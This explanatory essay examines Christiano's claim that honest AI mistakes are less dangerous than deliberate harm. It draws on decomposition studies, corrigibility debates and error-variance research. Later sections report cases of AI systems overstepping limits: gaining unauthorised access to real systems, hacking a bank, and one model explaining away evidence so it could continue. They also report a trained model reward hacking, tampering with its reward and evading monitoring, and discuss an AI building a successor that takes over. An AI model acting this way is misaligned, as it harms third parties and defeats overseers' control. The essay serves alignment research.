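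OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), which Christiano co-wrote, applied a fixed split to a realistic task. A model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised the summaries until one remained. People who had read the books gave the best model's summaries 6 out of 7 roughly 5% of the time and 5 out of 7 about 15% of the time. Human-written summaries averaged about 6. The method is easy to apply because cutting a book by length requires no understanding of it, but whoever summarises an early section cannot know which details will matter later.

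### When language models do the splitting

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how reliable small steps can be. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. A small model, GPT-4.1 mini, chose each move separately, seeing only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead, discarding any that were too long or badly formatted.

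If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a single attempt at each move would produce about 1,000 errors. If an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, a wrong answer wins only about once in a billion moves, so the whole run has a 99.9% chance of being perfect. This assumes that errors are independent, which was not entirely true, since one move took 18 rounds of voting. The run still finished without a mistake. But every prompt contained the full strategy, because Meyerson and colleagues wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan, not come up with one.

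Recursive language models have to find their own way to split a task. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method in which a program stores a long input outside the model. The model writes code to inspect parts of the input and to call further copies of a model on the pieces. On a task that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone and 58.0 with this method. A version that could use code but not call other copies scored 43.9, so code accounted for much of the gain.

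The researchers also tried long reasoning problems, with and without hints about how to split them. These are the percentages that GPT-5.2 solved:

| Subject | Model alone | Choosing its own splits | With hints on splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
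| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In chess and logic, the model did very well when it decided for itself how to split the problems. In mathematics and computer science, it did far worse with the method than without it until the researchers told it how to divide the problems. So it could solve the pieces, and much of the difficulty was in finding them. Too much splitting can also be a problem. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with two other models, reports overthinking and redundant calls that greatly increased the running time.

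Training helps when a new task resembles an old one. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained recursive models on short tasks and found that the ways of splitting tasks the models learned carried over to versions 2 to 64 times longer. They also carried over between subjects that call for the same kind of split, for example from matching texts by writing style to matching mathematics problems. On eight harder benchmarks that did not directly share the structure of the training tasks, the same training raised a strong model's average score only from 46.1 to 48.5.

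A different approach raised it to 58.5. Claude Opus 5.5, a more capable model, studied separate examples of each kind of task and worked out how to split it. The researchers then trained the weaker model on artificial tasks built around those ways of splitting. Iterated amplification cannot count on help from a more capable model, because its overseers are supposed to find the splits using only the models they have already trained.

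Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab explain their successes by saying that splitting works when each call receives something the model already knows how to handle, even if the whole task is new. This explanation also limits what their successes mean for Stuhlmüller's question, because he was asking about tasks where some of the pieces are new as well.

### Teaching people a machine's concepts

It may be possible to teach H a concept that H lacks. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They searched inside AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself to play, for concepts that did not appear in human games but that another network could learn. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and all four did better when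 tested on new positions.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Stuhlmüller's case, because nobody had described the concepts beforehand and the grandmasters learned them from examples. But only four grandmasters took part, and each had spent a lifetime learning related ideas. Chess also has a clear standard of success, so the researchers could measure whether a concept led to better moves, which is much like Christiano's first test for "elegant". His second test would require the grandmasters to work out what else AlphaZero infers from a concept and decide whether they approve. Finding better moves does not show that they could do this.

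## Whether honest mistakes are less dangerous than deliberate harm

Christiano's case for tolerating honest mistakes rests partly on two points he made in the chat: a harm that neither side knows about rarely earns a higher score, and a well-meaning person could make the same error. It also rests on corrigibility. A user who stays informed and in control can find and correct a mistake, whereas an AI pursuing the harmful result would have a reason to prevent the correction.

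### Implicit extortion

Christiano granted Saunders' point that an unknown harm can sometimes raise a score, and took his example from his own post, *Implicit extortion* (2018). In implicit extortion, the manipulator does damage whenever the target fails to do what the manipulator wants, but never makes a threat. A target that learns by trial and error finds that refusing goes badly, and gives in without realising that anyone is manipulating it. For example, an AI that manages a product may notice that people get angry whenever it changes the product. It may have no way to tell whether customers dislike change or a rival runs a smear campaign each time.

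Punishing a target for refusing to pay can be profitable even when the punishment is expensive. Suppose a manipulator repeatedly asks for $100 and spends $500 to cause $150 of damage after each refusal. The target learns to pay because refusing costs it more, but it still refuses occasionally, say one time in ten, to see what happens. Over ten requests, the manipulator collects $900 and spends $500. If the target refuses only one time in a hundred, the manipulator collects $9,900 over a hundred requests and still spends only $500. The manipulator can also avoid having to punish a long run of early refusals by rewarding payment at first, for instance by returning $20 for every $10. It then switches to punishment once the target pays reliably.

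Under implicit extortion, an AI ends up serving an extortionist while still trying to serve its user. Christiano wanted a definition of alignment narrow enough that such an AI could still count as aligned, just as an aligned AI can lose at chess. People are vulnerable too. He imagined, for example, a social network that subtly punishes users who do not visit regularly. He did not think implicit extortion posed an existential risk, because any agent can use it against any other, so it wastes resources but does not seem to shift power towards one side. An unaligned AI, by contrast, takes influence away from human values.

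A commenter pointed out that extorting someone takes about as much long-term planning as resisting extortion. If people can align only short-sighted AIs, while unaligned AIs can plan far ahead, the unaligned ones may gain influence. Christiano agreed that this could happen but thought it had little to do with extortion in particular. He offered to soften his conclusion from "should wash out" to saying that the effect does not seem large. The damage an honest mistake does may still depend on who else can exploit it.

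### The hacked bank

In April 2018, in the comments under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai gave a simpler example. In it, he asks an AI to make him some money, and it hacks into his bank undetectably, not knowing that this is against his morals.

Christiano considered the hack a failure of competence rather than corrigibility. He thought a capable system would probably avoid it, and that it was not nearly severe enough to put the system beyond correction. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI hid the hack because it expected Dai to correct it, or if it cut back the usual ways of getting his feedback. An AI has to do such things actively, so Christiano thought developers had a better chance of preventing them.

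But Dai cannot correct a theft he does not know about. The AI sees nothing wrong, so it has no particular reason to mention the theft. He can correct it only if the AI routinely reports its actions or someone checks them. An AI that misjudges what its user would object to may also misjudge what the user would want reported.

Dai also asked how a well-meaning H could train an unaligned AI through a misunderstanding, and why Christiano would then call H aligned but not the AI. Christiano replied that a giant organisation made of aligned agents can be unaligned. In his example, if H asks helpers only for the fastest way to make toast, without asking for the pros and cons at the same time, the search may settle on a plan that includes stopping a meddlesome human from interfering. H would have made an honest mistake, but the resulting system would work against its user's control.

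### Compounding errors and unaligned successors

Christiano hopes that mistakes will be corrected because of what he calls a "basin of attraction", like a bowl in which a ball rolls back towards the centre. Dai quotes the argument in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). An AI with a slightly wrong version of its overseer's preferences will normally build successors that share its own version, so the error persists or grows. A corrigible AI tries to build successors that share the overseer's actual preferences. Its approximation of those preferences may be rough, but it includes the overseer's preference for improving the approximation. Developers then need only get close enough at the start for later systems to move closer.

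In *Amplification Discussion Notes*, Saunders asked whether honest mistakes are less dangerous than deliberate harm. The commenter who replied thought a basin of attraction was plausible, but saw no strong reason to expect one or to expect that people could tell whether they were in it. Outside such a basin, errors may compound.

A toy model shows why it may be hard to tell early on whether errors will level off or keep growing. Suppose each generation of AI adds one unit of new error. If each generation also removes half of the error it inherits, the total never reaches two units. If it removes none, the total after 20 generations is 20 units. If inherited error instead grows by a tenth each generation, the total after 20 generations is about 57 units. But after two generations the totals are 1.5, 2 and 2.1, so developers who could measure error only roughly might not know which case they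 were in.

The commenter's other worry was the "progeny alignment problem", in which a mistaken AI builds an unaligned successor. An AI might do this before it is smart enough to see the danger. Or it might see the danger but could take so long to solve the problem that less careful competitors overtake it. An AI that gives less weight to later events might also knowingly build a successor that is useful during the period the AI cares about and takes over afterwards. If the AI discounts the future by 10% a year, a catastrophe 50 years away counts for about half a percent of one today.

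The commenter thought only the first of these clearly needed a solution. The last is not an honest mistake, because the AI knows what its successor will do. One could reply that people recognise the danger, so an aligned AI should too, but the commenter objected that this assumes developers already have an aligned AI.

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders had already listed safe design of successors among the things Christiano did not claim. An AI that builds an unaligned successor by mistake therefore does not contradict what Christiano promised. But it has caused an alignment failure, which weakens his claim that honest mistakes are much less concerning than deliberate harm.

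### Whether corrigibility corrects its own errors

Dai's 2022 post raises a problem with the basin even if the AI is corrigible. The overseer's own values may be distorted, for example by an ideology, a habit of avoiding counterarguments or messages that an AI has optimised to persuade. A corrigible AI would preserve those distortions unless people tend to correct their own values over time. Dai argued that such a tendency would also help systems that try to learn human values directly, so corrigibility would lose some of its advantage.

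One commenter replied that the basin may be narrow in some directions and wide in others, so careful developers could stay inside it. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, because he estimated that at most three people were working full-time on the relevant philosophical questions. Another commenter thought corrigibility was still better at preventing wrong values from becoming permanent. Dai was not convinced, because an overseer unwilling to reconsider their values could make them permanent with a corrigible AI too.

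*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025) raises a different objection, that developers will run out of visible errors before they have fixed the important ones. It gives the analogy of a shipbuilder who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests will reveal leaks and drag, but to prepare for the storm, the builder needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

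Developers test an AI in a laboratory, where it has little power and has not yet thought much about improving itself. It faces harder conditions later, after it has helped run ten large research projects and redesigned parts of itself. Developers can train away any bad behaviour they see in the laboratory, but they may not know whether they removed its cause or taught the system to pass the test. The author does not expect a corrigible AI to help much, because it too would have to guess how it will change. They accept that repeated testing improves the odds, but think the benefit soon levels off.

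A commenter asked why the AI could not notice and report a flaw as it emerges. The author agreed that this was possible but thought most such changes would happen too quickly, as when a person realises that a habit is working against them. The commenter replied that people often take a long time to change a habit, and that religious believers often lose their faith in stages. The author accepted religion as a decent analogy, with developers in the role of a pastor who tries to catch each doubt early.

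Another commenter argued that correction would get easier as AI improves, because an AI that knows it serves someone whose interests it does not fully understand will look for evidence about those interests and become better at interpreting it. The author replied that the dangerous flaws are those the AI would not want to correct even after thinking them through.

An AI would want to correct an honest mistake once it understood it, so an honest mistake is not a flaw of that kind. The critique therefore leaves much of Christiano's distinction intact. But it casts doubt on whether developers can use the distinction, because an AI that is only mistaken and an AI with a hidden flaw in its motives may pass all the same tests.

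### Erratic and consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models fail in a consistent direction or at random. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has high bias, and one that picks a different wrong answer each time has high variance. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

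Variance's share of error rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, although that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a goal. As model size increased, the models' ability to learn the right goal improved faster than their ability to stay on course.

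Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This gives Christiano some support, because an AI that behaves differently each time is probably not carrying out a plan against its user. The conclusion also supports the worry about compounding errors, because variance usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, and many real-world actions are irreversible.

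However, honest mistakes are not always random. An AI that does not know its user objects to hacking may hack the bank every time, and averaging its answers would not correct that misunderstanding. Suppose that 80% of a model's error is variance and 20% is bias. Averaging 32 answers divides the variance by 32, from 80 to 2.5, but leaves the bias at 20, which is then 89% of the remaining error.

The study also left out the case that matters most for deliberate harm, in which developers reward the wrong thing. The researchers believed the rewards in their tasks had no serious flaws. They worry that when rewards are flawed, the resulting bias will dominate as models become more capable.

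### When a developer's mistake changes the model

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately created that case at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They trained a large Claude model on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat. In simulated tests, the model then attacked other organisations' computer systems to steal answers, in one case after it had described the target as real. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the model had never made an unauthorised attack in these tests.

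Even if a developer had left those flaws in place by accident, the model's conduct would not have been an honest mistake. Its written reasoning was strongly focused on satisfying whatever graded its work. This blurs Christiano's distinction because a developer's honest mistake can lead to deliberate misconduct by the model.

The change also had limits. The model appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek rewards beyond the current task. But its good behaviour elsewhere made the problem hard to detect with ordinary tests, as one would expect from the December 2025 critique.

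Successors might also inherit a trait through data that looks harmless. In 2025, researchers reported an effect called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a "student" model on only the numbers, and the student sometimes showed the same preference for cats. Distillation in iterated amplification also trains one model on another's output, so a similar effect could pass an unwanted trait to a successor even if an overseer checked every example.

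Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. It appeared in some models when they used LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaves the rest unchanged, but disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended heavily on context. In one test, a student model that had inherited a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it saw the same opening instructions as in training, and in 12.9% without those instructions. The figure before training was 8.9%.

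This is weak evidence that unwanted traits will pass from one generation to the next. Nief and colleagues could not examine the OpenAI models in which the original researchers reliably found the effect, because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works. Their results still suggest that developers who use LoRA should test a student in the context used in its training, where an inherited trait is most likely to appear.

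### Mistakes in the real world

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In some, it submitted a form it should not have or worked around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and notified the government agencies involved. It also restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, as IANS reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Christiano expected mistakes to be correctable in this way, though it is less clear that working around a restriction is a mistake.

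A more serious group of incidents shows how hard it can be to tell honest mistakes from deliberate harm. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic had described three of the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

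Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, because correcting the false belief behind an honest mistake should change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The case resembles Dai's bank example, and the result supports Christiano's view of it.

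Claude Mythos 5 responded differently. It had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Stronger signs that the environment was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. The model seems to have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

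Under Christiano's rule, a harm is not malign if the generator does not know about it. The rule does not handle this case well, because a model can avoid knowing about a harm by explaining away the evidence. Training may reward this if the explanation lets the model finish more tasks. Anthropic did not find that its training had increased biased reasoning, and it could not identify a single cause. Its tests also showed that the reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident would have persuaded one of its monitors that no real harm was occurring, so the evaluator would have shared the generator's mistake.

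All the models stayed within their assigned tasks, and Anthropic found no attempts to hide what they had done, so people could still investigate and correct them. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour in a real one is uncertain. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, because none had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic cited the difficulty of building representative tests as one reason it supports pacing frontier AI development.
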